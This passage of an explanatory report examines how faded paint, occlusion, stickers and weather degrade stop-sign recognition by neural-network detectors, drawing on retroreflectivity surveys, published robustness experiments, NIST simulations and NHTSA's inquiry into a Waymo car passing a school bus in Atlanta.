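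For signs already in service, the numerical minimums are for retroreflectivity, which is how strongly a sign returns headlight light towards the vehicle it came from. It is measured in candelas per lux per square metre (cd/lx/m²). On a stop sign, white must stay at 35 or more and red at 7 or more, and the white value must be at least three times the red value. The table that contains these minimums has none for daytime colour. The current revision of the manual took effect in March 2026, according to FHWA's *Previous Editions of the MUTCD*, and did not change these values. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists only one change to the table, a new name for one warning sign.

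These minimums also don't guarantee the condition of any particular sign. FHWA requires each road agency to use a method designed to keep its signs above the minimums, and an agency that does so complies even if some of its signs fall below them. The manual's provision on replacing deteriorated signs uses "should", which makes it guidance and not a requirement. A developer therefore can't treat 35 and 7 as the lowest values that a vehicle's camera will encounter.

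### How red sheeting ages

A typical stop sign consists of white reflective sheeting under a layer of transparent red ink, with gaps in the ink for the letters. The ink absorbs green and blue light and lets red light through. Sunlight slowly breaks down the ink's colour, so the background reflects more green and blue, turns pink and becomes lighter. The letters stay roughly as they were, so they contrast less with the background. FHWA warns that a faded red background can make a stop sign harder for human drivers to detect and read, even in the daytime. Fading affects people less than it affects some networks.

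At night, the sign depends on tiny glass beads or prisms in the sheeting. *Sign Retroreflectivity Study* (Bischoff and Bullock, 2002) explains that a bead bends incoming light onto a reflecting surface behind it and bends it again on the way out, sending it back towards the headlights. On the red part of the sign, the light also passes through the ink twice.

Ageing has two opposite effects on how bright the red background looks at night. As the sheeting deteriorates, the letters and background both return less light. As the red ink fades, it absorbs less light, so the background returns more. A sign that measures 200 for white and 80 for red easily exceeds both minimums but fails because its white-to-red ratio is only 2.5 to 1. A sign that measures 60 and 15 is much dimmer but passes, with a ratio of 4 to 1. Without the ratio requirement, a sign whose red had faded almost to white could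 pass.

The amount of returned light that reaches a camera depends on the camera's position. The observation angle is the angle at the sign between the incoming headlight beam and the line back to the viewer. FHWA's minimums apply at 0.2 degrees, roughly the angle for a driver 150 metres away whose eyes are half a metre above the headlights. Bischoff and Bullock note that small increases in this angle can reduce the returned light considerably. A roof camera 1.2 metres above the headlights would have an angle of about 0.45 degrees at the same distance, so a sign could look dimmer to the camera than to a driver in an ordinary car.

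Dirt dims signs too, though rain or washing can remove it. In studies that Bischoff and Bullock reviewed, washing made a common type of sheeting 8% brighter in one and 24% brighter in another, perhaps because the second study had few signs and did not let them dry completely. Most of the studies also found that the direction a sign faces does not predict its condition well. One noticed that south-facing signs, especially red ones, tended to return less light. If that pattern holds, stop signs facing northbound traffic in the United States tend to be slightly more worn than those facing southbound traffic.

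### How many signs are worn out

Bischoff and Bullock measured signs along Indiana roads in 2001 and 2002, including 415 red ones in service. They took three retroreflectivity readings of each colour, wiped the sign with a dry mop and took three more. All the signs in their analysis had Type III sheeting, a high-intensity kind that is three to four times as retroreflective as the basic Type I. Four of the red signs, or about 1%, had an average reading below the minimum that FHWA was then proposing for red. When the researchers used each sign's lowest reading instead of its average, the number rose to six, because an average can hide a patch that reflects poorly.

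The Indiana sample probably contains more old signs than the roads did, since the researchers looked for routes where signs were close to ten years old. They fitted a straight line to the average readings for red:

retroreflectivity of red = 51.8 − 2.03 × age in years

A red sign can meet the minimum for returned light and still have lost much of its colour. At ten years the line gives about 31.5, more than four times today's minimum of 7, though age explains only about a third of the variation between signs. But Bischoff and Bullock advise against leaving red signs out for longer than ten years, because "the red coloring at that point has faded too much". They conclude that white and yellow signs can safely stay out for twelve.

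North Carolina's signs were in worse condition than Indiana's. Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues (2006), in *Designing an Efficient Nighttime Sign Inspection Procedure to Ensure Motorist Safety*, accompanied the state's inspectors at night and measured the same signs the next day. Of the Type I signs, 54% fell below the proposed minimum, while almost all the Type III signs were well above it. These figures cover all colours, with no separate share for stop signs. The type of sheeting probably explains much of the difference between the two states. North Carolina was already using Type III for 89% of its replacements.

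The state's inspectors judged signs by eye, and their decisions on red Type I signs agreed with the instrument 74% of the time. They seldom rejected a good sign but left quite a few poor ones standing. Rasdorf and colleagues estimated that the state replaced 6.9% of its signs a year for all reasons. At that rate an average sign would stay up for 14 or 15 years, well past the age at which Bischoff and Bullock would take down a red one.

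Both surveys are about twenty years old, and both measured how much headlight the signs reflected. Neither gives the share of stop signs whose red looks pale by day, which is what matters for a camera in sunlight. Suppose, though, that 1% of stop signs have lost their red, in line with the Indiana figure. In the earlier example with two cues, a pale octagon passed the 0.5 threshold only once almost 10% of the stop signs in training had faded. Street images collected at random would contain far too few faded signs to reach that share, so a developer would have to seek them out.

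### A rule that requires red

Before neural networks became the standard method, engineers often wrote rules for detecting signs by colour and shape. Kehtarnavaz and co-authors published an early stop sign detector of this kind in 1993. A program might keep only the pixels that are red enough, then check whether they form an octagon. Such a rule is easy to analyse, so we can see exactly how fading can make a detector miss a sign.

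A digital image stores each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The HSV colour system converts them into hue (the kind of colour), saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and value (its brightness). Saturation is

S = (largest − smallest) / largest

where "largest" and "smallest" refer to the pixel's three values. Take a new sign with a red of (180, 30, 40) and a faded one of (200, 140, 140), both invented for illustration. The new red has a saturation of (180 − 30)/180 = 0.83. The faded red has (200 − 140)/200 = 0.30. A rule that requires at least 0.5 accepts the new sign and rejects the faded one, although the hue has moved by only 4 degrees on a circle of 360 and both are still red.

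If the colour moves steadily from the new red to the faded one, its saturation reaches 0.5 when the change is 60% complete. The program accepts the red until that point, then abruptly drops the sign's background from its list of candidates, however sharp the outline and lettering are.

Haze and glare make a sign fail at an earlier stage of fading. A sign halfway between the two reds has a colour of (190, 85, 90) and a saturation of 0.55, so it passes. Haze that adds 40 to each value changes the colour to (230, 125, 130) and lowers the saturation to 0.46, so the sign fails. A shadow that halves all three values leaves the saturation unchanged, so the sign would still pass.

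Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would recover the faded sign. It would also admit a brick wall coloured (170, 110, 95), which has a saturation of 0.44 and a hue close to red. The shape check would then have to reject many more candidates.

The faded red is also far outside the federal limits. If the pixel values are standard screen colours (sRGB) that reproduce the sign in daylight, the new red has chromaticity coordinates of about (0.587, 0.322), at the edge of the permitted region. The faded red is at about (0.379, 0.329), most of the way to neutral white. Its luminance factor is about 33%, nearly three times the maximum for red on beaded sheeting and higher than the minimum for white. A passenger could still read "STOP" on the sign if the letters were bright enough.

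### Why greyscale and negative images are different from fading

Photographing thousands of faded signs takes time, so researchers have often changed the colours of existing images instead. Two common changes are converting the image to greyscale and reversing all its values to make a negative. The table shows both changes applied to the new sign from the example, whose letters have RGB values of (230, 230, 230). Its last column gives the letters' grey level minus the background's, where grey level is the usual weighted average 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

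| Version of the sign | Background | Letters | Saturation of background | Letters minus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | (180, 30, 40) | (230, 230, 230) | 0.83 | +154 |
| Faded | (200, 140, 140) | (230, 230, 230) | 0.30 | +72 |
| New, in greyscale | (76, 76, 76) | (230, 230, 230) | 0 | +154 |
| New, as a negative | (75, 225, 215) | (25, 25, 25) | 0.67 | −154 |

Fading weakens a stop sign's colour and roughly halves its contrast, but the sign stays reddish with lighter letters. The greyscale version has no colour but keeps its full contrast, so it may be harder or easier to recognise than a faded sign, depending on whether a network relies more on colour or on contrast. The negative has dark letters on a bright blue-green background, which sunlight would not produce. This is a much more drastic change than fading, so results on negatives can't be used to predict how often a network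 would miss a faded sign.

### The negative-image experiment

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) used negatives to test whether networks learn what defines a class. They trained a small convolutional network on GTSRB, the German traffic sign benchmark, with every picture shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then tested it on ordinary images and on their negatives, made by subtracting each pixel value (between 0 and 1) from 1, which keeps every edge in place. They repeated the experiment with greyscale versions and asked ten people to classify samples of each kind.

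| Who classified the images | Type of image | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | colour | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Network | greyscale | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| Ten people | colour | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| Ten people | greyscale | 98.00% | 96.41% |

The network matched the people on the ordinary colour images. On the negatives, it got about 11,000 of the 12,630 test images wrong, while the people's accuracy fell by just over one percentage point. The network still did better than random guessing, which would have scored 3.76%.

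A network trained on greyscale images can't use hue, yet its accuracy fell just as far when light and dark were swapped, so hue is not the only thing that matters. The network had learned to depend on where the light and dark areas were. A colour negative both reverses brightness and changes hue, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes on the colour network.

The people had pictures of the sign classes in front of them and did not know that some of the samples were negatives. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that people notice when colour no longer helps and rely instead on the feature that best distinguishes the sign. To illustrate this, they drew an octagon, a diamond and an inverted triangle that did not look exactly like any sign in the benchmark. People can easily match each drawing to a sign, because only one class has each shape. The network always applies the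 filters it learned in training, even if the colours they respond to no longer help identify the sign.

The same team found evidence that variety in the training data matters. They trained a network of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its accuracy fell from 83.17% on ordinary images to 46.16% on negatives. It therefore kept more than half of its accuracy, while the network trained on colour images of signs kept about an eighth. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to colour, because birds and cars come in many colours but every stop sign in GTSRB has the same design. The comparison isn't exact, since guessing among ten classes is easier than guessing among GTSRB's 43, but the result fits the argument that a network learns to do without a colour when the training images often lack it.

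More training images did not help when they lacked the relevant kind of variation. With handwritten digits, adding shifted and mirrored copies to the training set left accuracy on ordinary images at about 99%, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65% to 12.38%. Training an existing sign network further on negatives raised its accuracy on them but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images, because the extra training contained only negatives.

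In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tested a small classifier on cropped images of signs. Their results show that a network can match people on a standard sign test while depending on colour and brightness in a way that people don't. The results don't give a failure rate for current systems or for sun-faded signs.

### Taking the colour out

The CURE-TSR dataset includes a milder change, decolourisation, which resembles fading in one respect because it gradually removes colour from the whole frame. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used visual effects software to add decolourisation and eleven other kinds of difficulty, each at five levels of severity, to street videos from Belgium. The others included blur, overexposure, rain, snow, darkness and codec errors, which are video compression faults that can shift parts of the picture.

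The team trained several simple classifiers on 7,292 unaltered pictures of 14 types of sign, including stop signs. These classifiers used colour values, brightness alone, or histograms of oriented gradients (HoG), which summarise the directions of edges. The team also trained a small convolutional network. The test set had 3,334 images for each combination of kind and level of difficulty, or 200,040 in all.

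| Difficulty, at high severity | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Darkening | a few percent at most |
| Decolourisation | at least 10% for colour-based and HoG methods, none to speak of for brightness-based ones |
| Blur or overexposure | at least 27% for every method |
| Codec errors | at least 46% for every method |

Losing colour therefore did less damage than losing detail. Temel and colleagues conclude that the most harmful conditions are those that remove or displace the sign's structure. Fading should therefore matter less when the lettering is still crisp, which fits the greyscale row in the earlier table, where the letters keep all their contrast. The brightness-based methods held up because they had never used colour. A vehicle could in principle gain the same protection by including a brightness-based classifier's output in its decision, although such a classifier would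 perform worse wherever colour is the best evidence.

The decolourisation loss is much smaller than the drop of 86 percentage points on negatives, but the two experiments used different classifiers, signs and countries. The difference in size reflects how drastic each change is more than how dangerous fading might be. The 10% figure is also a lower bound for simple methods, and Temel and colleagues plot the convolutional network's result on decolourised images without stating its value.

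Decolourisation may understate the effect of real fading for two reasons. First, a bleached sign loses contrast as well as colour. The lost contrast makes it resemble an overexposed sign, and overexposure lowered every method's performance by at least 27%. That figure may overstate the effect of fading, though, because overexposure can erase lettering completely. Second, decolourisation removes colour from the whole scene. On a real street, a faded stop sign stands among red cars, shop fronts and brighter signs, and a detector that relies on red can respond to those instead. CURE-TSR doesn't test this because its classifiers received images already cropped to the sign.

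The results for darkening help explain why fading is hard to correct. Temel and colleagues rescaled every image before classification, which made all their methods less sensitive to darkness. Darkness multiplies the red, green and blue values by roughly the same factor, so rescaling cancels much of it. Fading raises green and blue far more than red (in the example, green rises by 110, blue by 100 and red by 20), so scaling all three by the same factor cannot undo it.

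Temel and colleagues also tried adding difficult images to the training set. Adding altered versions of photographs already in the set lowered average accuracy by 0.45%. They also tried images from a driving simulator, which included new angles and lighting as well as the difficult conditions. These raised accuracy on decolourised images by 1.7% on average and by 3.2% for the convolutional network, though one of the colour-based classifiers became slightly worse.

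A closer imitation of fading would change only the sign, not the street around it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done this by simulating a sign with altered colour and contrast, and the dataset Synset Signset Germany adds synthetic wear. Researchers would still need measurements of real signs to know which shades of pink occur on the road and how often, and the retroreflectivity surveys in Indiana and North Carolina did not collect those measurements.

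## What happens when part of a sign is hidden?

Fading weakens a stop sign's colour but leaves its outline and lettering in place. Occlusion, where something in front of the sign hides part of it, can remove the outline, letters or colour from that part and leave the rest unaffected. The information a network loses depends on where the obstruction is as well as how much it covers.

### What the hidden part contained

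On an ordinary US stop sign, 30 inches across, the letters are 10 inches tall and run across the middle. A branch that hides a horizontal band as tall as the letters covers 40% of the face and the entire word, but leaves all eight corners of the octagon visible. A hedge that hides the bottom 10 inches covers 30% of the face and leaves the word intact, but hides four of the corners. A network that depends on lettering would miss the sign behind the branch, while one that depends on the outline might miss the sign behind the hedge, even though the hedge covers less.

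Much of the red is still visible in both cases. A colour rule like the one in the previous section would accept those pixels, but with the hedge in the way they no longer form an octagon, so a program that then checked the shape could still reject the sign.

A network can also treat a hidden cue as a missing one. In the earlier example with two cues, a red sign without a visible octagon scores 2.99 − 2.20 = 0.79, or 69%. Deducting 2.20 makes sense if the object has some other shape, but if a van is covering the outline, the shape is unknown. A model that took the van into account would deduct nothing and score 2.99, or 95%. Fading makes the deduction much more harmful. A faded sign with a visible outline scored about 9%, and with the outline hidden as well it scores −4.55 − 2.20 = −6.75, or about 0.1%.

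### Branches, poles, vans, snow and stickers

Tree foliage, grass and weeds are the most frequent obstructions of signs on rural highways, according to *Sign Visibility*, maintenance guidance from the Texas transport department (TxDOT). The guidance also lists snow and parked vehicles. In a British survey, RAC's *Blooming spring!*, 53% of drivers said they often came across obscured signs, and another 39% said signs were occasionally harder to see in the warmer months. Of those who had noticed obscured signs, 42% said they had accidentally broken a speed limit as a result, Lancefield (2024) reported in The Independent. The survey leaves out signs that foliage hid completely, because drivers can only report signs they eventually noticed.

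Branches, poles and vehicles stand between the camera and the sign, so the part they hide changes as the car moves. A thin pole covers a strip that moves across the sign, so successive frames may show different letters. Stickers, spray paint and snow on the sign cover the same part in every frame. Voting over several frames can therefore help with a pole but does little about a sticker.

A parked van can hide the whole sign for most of the approach. Suppose the camera travels along a straight line that passes 3 metres to the side of the sign, and a tall van stands at the kerb with its near side 2 metres from that line. If the front of the van is L metres short of the sign, the camera has a clear view of the sign's centre only when its own distance D satisfies

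D < 3L

The closer a parked van is to the sign, the nearer an approaching car must get before the sign becomes visible. If the van's front is 13 metres short of the sign, the sign becomes visible at 39 metres, which is just enough for an ordinary stop from 50 km/h. If the front is 5 metres short, the sign becomes visible at 15 metres. Until then the image contains no evidence of the sign, so this is information loss and no amount of training would help.

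Snow can also degrade the camera's image without sticking to the sign. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) explains that flakes can melt into slush on the lens and refreeze into an opaque blockage, while heavy snowfall changes the image's brightness and obscures the edges of objects. An experiment that pastes white patches onto a picture of a sign imitates only the snow stuck to the sign.

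### Location against size

The clearest evidence that it matters where a sign is covered comes from a 2022 experiment by Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, reported in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*. They trained 11 classifiers of well-known designs on GTSRB, then added pictures of ordinary stickers to the test images, matching each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph.

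In one method of placing stickers, a program chose stickers and positions at random and repeated this 100 times. In another, it tried each sticker in 100 random positions, kept the sticker and position that most increased the network's error, then added the next sticker the same way. Up to five random stickers, covering up to about 20% of the sign, did not significantly reduce accuracy. But two or three well-placed stickers on the sign for children crossing brought accuracy close to zero.

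The researchers also stuck the combinations found by the search onto real signs and filmed them from a moving car, starting 50 metres away. For comparison, they tested two earlier attacks designed to fool networks. One, RP2, puts designed patterns on sensitive parts of the sign. The other, the adversarial patch, is a single eye-catching pattern that can go anywhere. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on the video frames and the average share of the sign each method covered.

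| Sign | Clean | Searched stickers (18% covered) | RP2 (20% covered) | Adversarial patch (24% covered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 97.85% | 0.71% | 29.22% | 100% |
| Yield | 100% | 2.59% | 67.12% | 99.37% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.64% | 5.15% | 71.95% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 1.13% | 99.37% |

The adversarial patch had almost no effect, although it covered the most area. The classifiers failed on four of the five signs with ordinary stickers, which covered the least. On the speed limit sign, the stickers hid the 3 that distinguishes 30 from 20 or 80, so that failure is partly due to lost information.

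The networks still recognised the partly hidden stop sign in every field test. Bayzidi and colleagues attribute this to the sign's two distinctive features, the word and the octagon, neither of which resembles anything on the other signs in GTSRB. Their search for damaging positions found no particular part of the sign that was consistently vulnerable. These results are reassuring about casual vandalism, but the researchers filmed the stop sign test with only two of the 11 networks, and both were classifiers, not detectors.

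Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) found that a detector was sensitive to which part of a stop sign was hidden. In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, they trained YOLOv7, a widely used detector, to find stop signs, speed limits, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights, then covered parts of a stop sign with snow-like patches. The detector's confidence fell as the patches grew. It missed the sign when patches hid the upper part of the octagon, even though relatively little of the sign was covered, but not when the same amount of snow covered the bottom.

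A stop sign's outline is the same upside down, so its upper and lower halves contain the same information about its shape. The detector had apparently learned to rely on one half more than the other. One possible reason is that in photographs the top edge usually stands out against sky or trees, while the bottom edge meets a pole and sometimes an extra plate. Riya and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

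The same detector gave confidence above 80% to both a green octagonal stop sign and a red octagon with the letters "KFC" on it. For this network, the outline could compensate for missing red, and the lettering hardly seemed to matter. It only had to separate four classes, and the only octagonal one is easy to pick out. The test set contained nine stop signs, and the results on altered signs come from examples, so they show what a detector can learn but not how often it fails.

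The position of the hidden part also affects how well general-purpose AI models interpret a sign. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used four prompting methods to ask GPT-4o, a model that accepts both text and images, to explain 30 UK traffic signs. They covered each sign with either a block that rose from the bottom edge or a randomly placed rectangle, leaving between 10% and 80% of the sign visible. The quality of the answers fell more gradually when the block rose from the bottom, because the text and symbols that distinguish these signs are mostly near the top, where a random rectangle could cover them immediately.

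Noe and colleagues also found that good-sounding answers were less reliable when more of the sign was hidden. One AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a second decided whether it meant the same as a reference written by people. The second judge rejected 22% of the answers that scored above 7 when the whole sign was visible, and between 54% and 63% when 30% or less was visible. This judge was stricter than human readers, which probably inflates all of these rates but doesn't obviously explain the increase.

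### Training on hidden signs

Training a network on partly hidden signs is one way to separate information loss from a failure of the model. Gimaletdinova, Shaiakhmetov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*. Their new dataset contains 5,746 photographs of 26 types of sign, taken by volunteers on city streets. Some signs were fully visible, while trees, billboards or other objects partly hid the rest.

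The collection's three largest classes contain more than half of the photographs, while the ten smallest contain 4.4%. Because of this imbalance, the team used only 12 classes in the experiments and added images from another public dataset. The 12 include "give way", "no stopping" and a 40 km/h limit, but not the stop sign.

| Model | Signs used in training | Signs used in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
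| Team's own network | visible and partly hidden | mixed collection | 96% |
| VGG16 | visible and partly hidden | mixed collection | 99% |
| YOLO11x | visible only | visible | 95% |
| YOLO11x | visible only | partly hidden | 64% |
| EfficientNetB0 | visible only | partly hidden | 56.25% |
| ResNet | visible only | partly hidden | 52.08% |
| YOLO11x and the team's own network | visible, with shapes pasted on | partly hidden | 55–82% |

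The YOLO11x model was trained on 11,000 images of visible signs. Its error rate rose from 5% on visible signs to 36% on partly hidden ones, and it did worst when more than 50–60% of the sign was covered.

The scores of 96% and 99% suggest that most of the photographs still contained enough evidence to identify the sign. If so, much of YOLO11x's drop came from distribution shift rather than information loss. But Gimaletdinova and colleagues don't give separate scores for visible and hidden signs in the mixed tests, or explain how they divided the photographs between training and test sets. If both sets included pictures of the same street corner, a network could have recognised the corner instead of the sign.

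The figures for EfficientNetB0 and ResNet are weaker evidence. Without the models' accuracy on visible signs, we cannot tell how much of the error came from occlusion. Their scores also match 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48, so the test may have been very small. With 48 images, the uncertainty would be about 14 percentage points either way.

Clean pictures with squares and stripes pasted onto them were not an adequate substitute for real examples, as the last row of the table shows. A square has sharp edges and a uniform colour, while a branch has gaps, casts shadows and often blends into the trees behind it. A network can therefore learn to recognise a sign behind a square without learning to recognise one behind a branch. More realistic artificial obstructions might still help, and the researchers suggest combining them with real photographs.

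Shadows and bright patches of light can also disrupt recognition, even though they don't cover any of the sign. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) digitally added shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions to signs from GTSRB and a second dataset, PTSD. They designed all three attacks to look natural, and report high success rates against both specialised sign networks and general image classifiers. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, rotate and scale an image before classifying it, were the most resistant, especially to changes in lighting.

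Khan and colleagues were looking for damaging changes, so their success rates don't measure how often an ordinary shadow would cause an error. Digital attacks can also look more dangerous than they are. *REAP* (2023) is a benchmark that places attack patches on more than 14,000 signs in street photographs, with realistic angles and lighting. It found that success in simpler digital tests did not predict how well a patch would work in practice.

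Qualcomm's model for grading occlusion is more reliable at detecting whether any of a sign is hidden than at grading how much is hidden. It found 92% of the signs that were partly or fully hidden, and 93% of the signs it flagged were hidden to some degree. But it recognised only 74% of the clear signs as clear, so if Lazar and colleagues left every flagged sign out of a benchmark, they would also lose about a quarter of the clear ones.

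### Recognition before the stopping distance

Accuracy on photographs doesn't show whether a car would recognise a sign in time to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested this at NIST, mostly in a driving simulator called CARLA. A simulated car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) processed the view from its front camera. All five had learned from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects, including stop signs.

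The researchers calculate the stopping distance from the friction between tyres and road instead of a chosen deceleration. For a speed s in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f,

stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

With a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), a car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.4 metres while braking, a total of about 25.8 metres. The experiments use 25.55 metres instead. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25), the total rises to 50.7 metres.

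This is a lenient standard. The dry-road formula implies a deceleration of about 7.2 metres per second squared, more than twice the 3 metres per second squared of an ordinary firm stop. At that gentler rate, the same car would need about 43 metres. The researchers also kept the limit at 25.55 metres in simulated rain, though the car would need more distance to stop.

The standard is strict in another respect. The software sets any detector's confidence below 0.20 to zero, then averages the five values. The average has to reach 0.75 before the stopping distance and stay there. If two of the five detectors miss the sign, the average cannot exceed 0.6, even if the other three report full confidence. A car with a single good detector and a threshold of 0.5 might pass where these five fail.

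The first set of simulations contained 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four arrangements of the scene (3⁵ × 4). In the first arrangement, the sign was unobstructed. A parked ambulance hid a little of it in the second and more of it in the third. In the fourth, a fire engine stood behind the sign, which hides nothing but can make the sign's outline harder to separate from the background. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, bushes, a pole, a pedestrian, graffiti and altered signs.

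In many scenarios, average confidence passed 0.75 early enough. Vassilev and colleagues don't report how many scenarios failed. They describe the following cases because the detectors did badly in them, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, clear weather | about 0 | below 13.55 m |
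| Ambulance, rain at night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Ambulance, rain by day | about 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, heavy rain, fog and low sun | about 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather | about 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, glare | about 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, fog and low sun | about 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the clear-weather case with the ambulance, a car that began to react 13.55 metres from the sign would travel 13.4 metres during its one-second reaction time. It would reach the sign at almost full speed and stop about 12 metres beyond it. Even with a half-second reaction time, it would stop more than 5 metres past the sign. At about 31 km/h (19 mph), a car with a one-second reaction time would just have been able to stop at the sign.

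Lowering the threshold would not have helped in this case either, because average confidence at the stopping distance was close to zero. It would have helped with the tree, where the average of 0.70 was just below the threshold. However, confidence then rose and fell sharply until the car was about 8 metres away.

Across the whole first set, fog and a low sun were the most damaging weather conditions. But bad weather added only a metre or two to the delay in the ambulance cases, which suggests that the ambulance caused most of the delay. The detectors may have failed to use the visible part of the sign, or the ambulance may have left too little of it in view until the car came closer, as the van does in the earlier example. The study did not compare the detectors with people, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

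### Tests on a real road

The researchers also drove a car towards a real stop sign with a person standing in front of it. A human stayed in control, and the five detectors processed only the camera images, although the car also had lidar and radar.

In a run at 10 mph, average confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. At around 10 metres it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered by about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of roughly 6 metres. A planner that responded to each frame separately might have started braking and then released the brakes.

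In a run at 25 mph, average confidence was zero at the stopping distance of just under 20 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Engineers often treat disagreement between models as a warning of a possible error, but the detectors agreed closely while they were missing the sign, so this check would have given no warning.

The two runs confirm that late recognition and sudden drops in confidence can occur with real images. This matters because CARLA's graphics are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified and its camera images stay clear at speeds that would blur a real camera's. The runs don't show that speed caused the difference between them, because the person may not have hidden the same part of the sign at the same distances.

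These results don't show how often a commercial driving system would fail. The detectors were general-purpose models, not specialised for road signs. A commercial system would normally have been trained on far more street images, and might also use tracking or a map.

### The altered sign

In one group of simulations, the researchers changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture but left it unobstructed. These cases are the closest in the study to a worn sign. In clear weather, with the sun high, average confidence was about 0.65 when the car was between 44 and 35 metres away. It fell to 0.15 at 32 metres and rose to about 0.40 at the stopping distance. It then reached 0.70, dropped to 0.42 at 17 metres, and settled above 0.75 only at about 8 metres.

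The detectors' confidence was higher at 40 metres than at 32, although confidence would normally rise as a sign grows larger in the image. A closer view therefore did not reliably help. At 32 metres the detectors' outputs also largely matched, because most of them missed the sign.

The experiment can't show that colour caused the drop in confidence, because the sign's contrast and texture changed too. Any of the three changes, or a combination, could have caused it. Separating their effects would require eight versions of the sign, one for each combination of original and altered colour, contrast and texture. If confidence fell whenever the colour changed, whatever the contrast and texture, that would be good evidence that the detectors depended on red.

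## Have vehicles on public roads failed this way?

If a driverless car goes past a faded stop sign on a public road without stopping, investigators have only the recordings. They can't change the sign's colour and repeat the same approach, as researchers can in a simulator. The fading may have caused the detector to miss the sign, or a parked van may have hidden it until it was too late. The map may also have tied the sign to another lane, or the detector may have found the sign and the planner may have failed to stop the car.

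### What would prove a shortcut failure

Investigators would need images from the vehicle's own cameras in which a person can identify the sign while there is still room to stop. Without these images, they could not rule out information loss. They would also need the perception log, which lists the objects the software detected in each frame and its confidence in each. If the log shows a stop sign with a confidence of 0.95 throughout the approach, the fault lies in a later part of the system.

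The images and the log could show that the system missed a visible sign, but not why. To find the cause, engineers could replay the recorded frames through the same version of the software, first unchanged, to check that it misses the sign again, and then with only the sign's red colour restored. Suppose that confidence rises from 0.30 to 0.85 (invented figures). This would be strong evidence that the missing red caused the miss, provided that other edits, such as sharpening the letters, left confidence near 0.30. If those edits also raised confidence, a slightly clearer image might have been enough for the software to detect the sign.

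Outsiders can rarely prove that a car failed this way, because a bystander's video shows what the car did but not what its software detected. Some misses also go unnoticed. When a driver assistance system misses a stop sign, the driver usually brakes, so there is no crash or ticket. A driverless car may stop correctly because the sign is on its map, even if its cameras missed it. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that such failures don't happen. Tesla warns in its manual that its system can miss signs, but the warning doesn't document an incident.

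False alarms are also hard to confirm. In an earlier experiment, a research detector identified a red octagon with "KFC" on it as a stop sign. If a car on a public road brakes beside a similar advertisement, it may be braking for something else, so confirming the error would require a log showing that the car detected a stop sign there.

Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in a series of incidents with school buses, and a large amount of evidence has not established the cause. American school buses have a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side while red lights flash. Drivers may proceed from an ordinary stop sign once the way is clear, but Texas law requires them to remain stopped for a bus while its signals are on. A vehicle cannot determine which rule applies from a close-up image of the sign alone.

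### The Atlanta school bus

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side. It passed close to students getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

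Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway and that the car could not see the flashing lights or stop sign, according to the news article *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. This is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, when the stop arm was on the far side of the bus, and would be a case of information loss. But there were other signs that the bus was unloading: students were getting off, and the bus had extended its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. The car also drove past the stop arm after rounding the bus. Waymo's explanation doesn't make clear whether the software detected the arm then, or detected it too late to matter.

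NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25013 on 17 October, based on one media report. The agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### Waymo's update and recall

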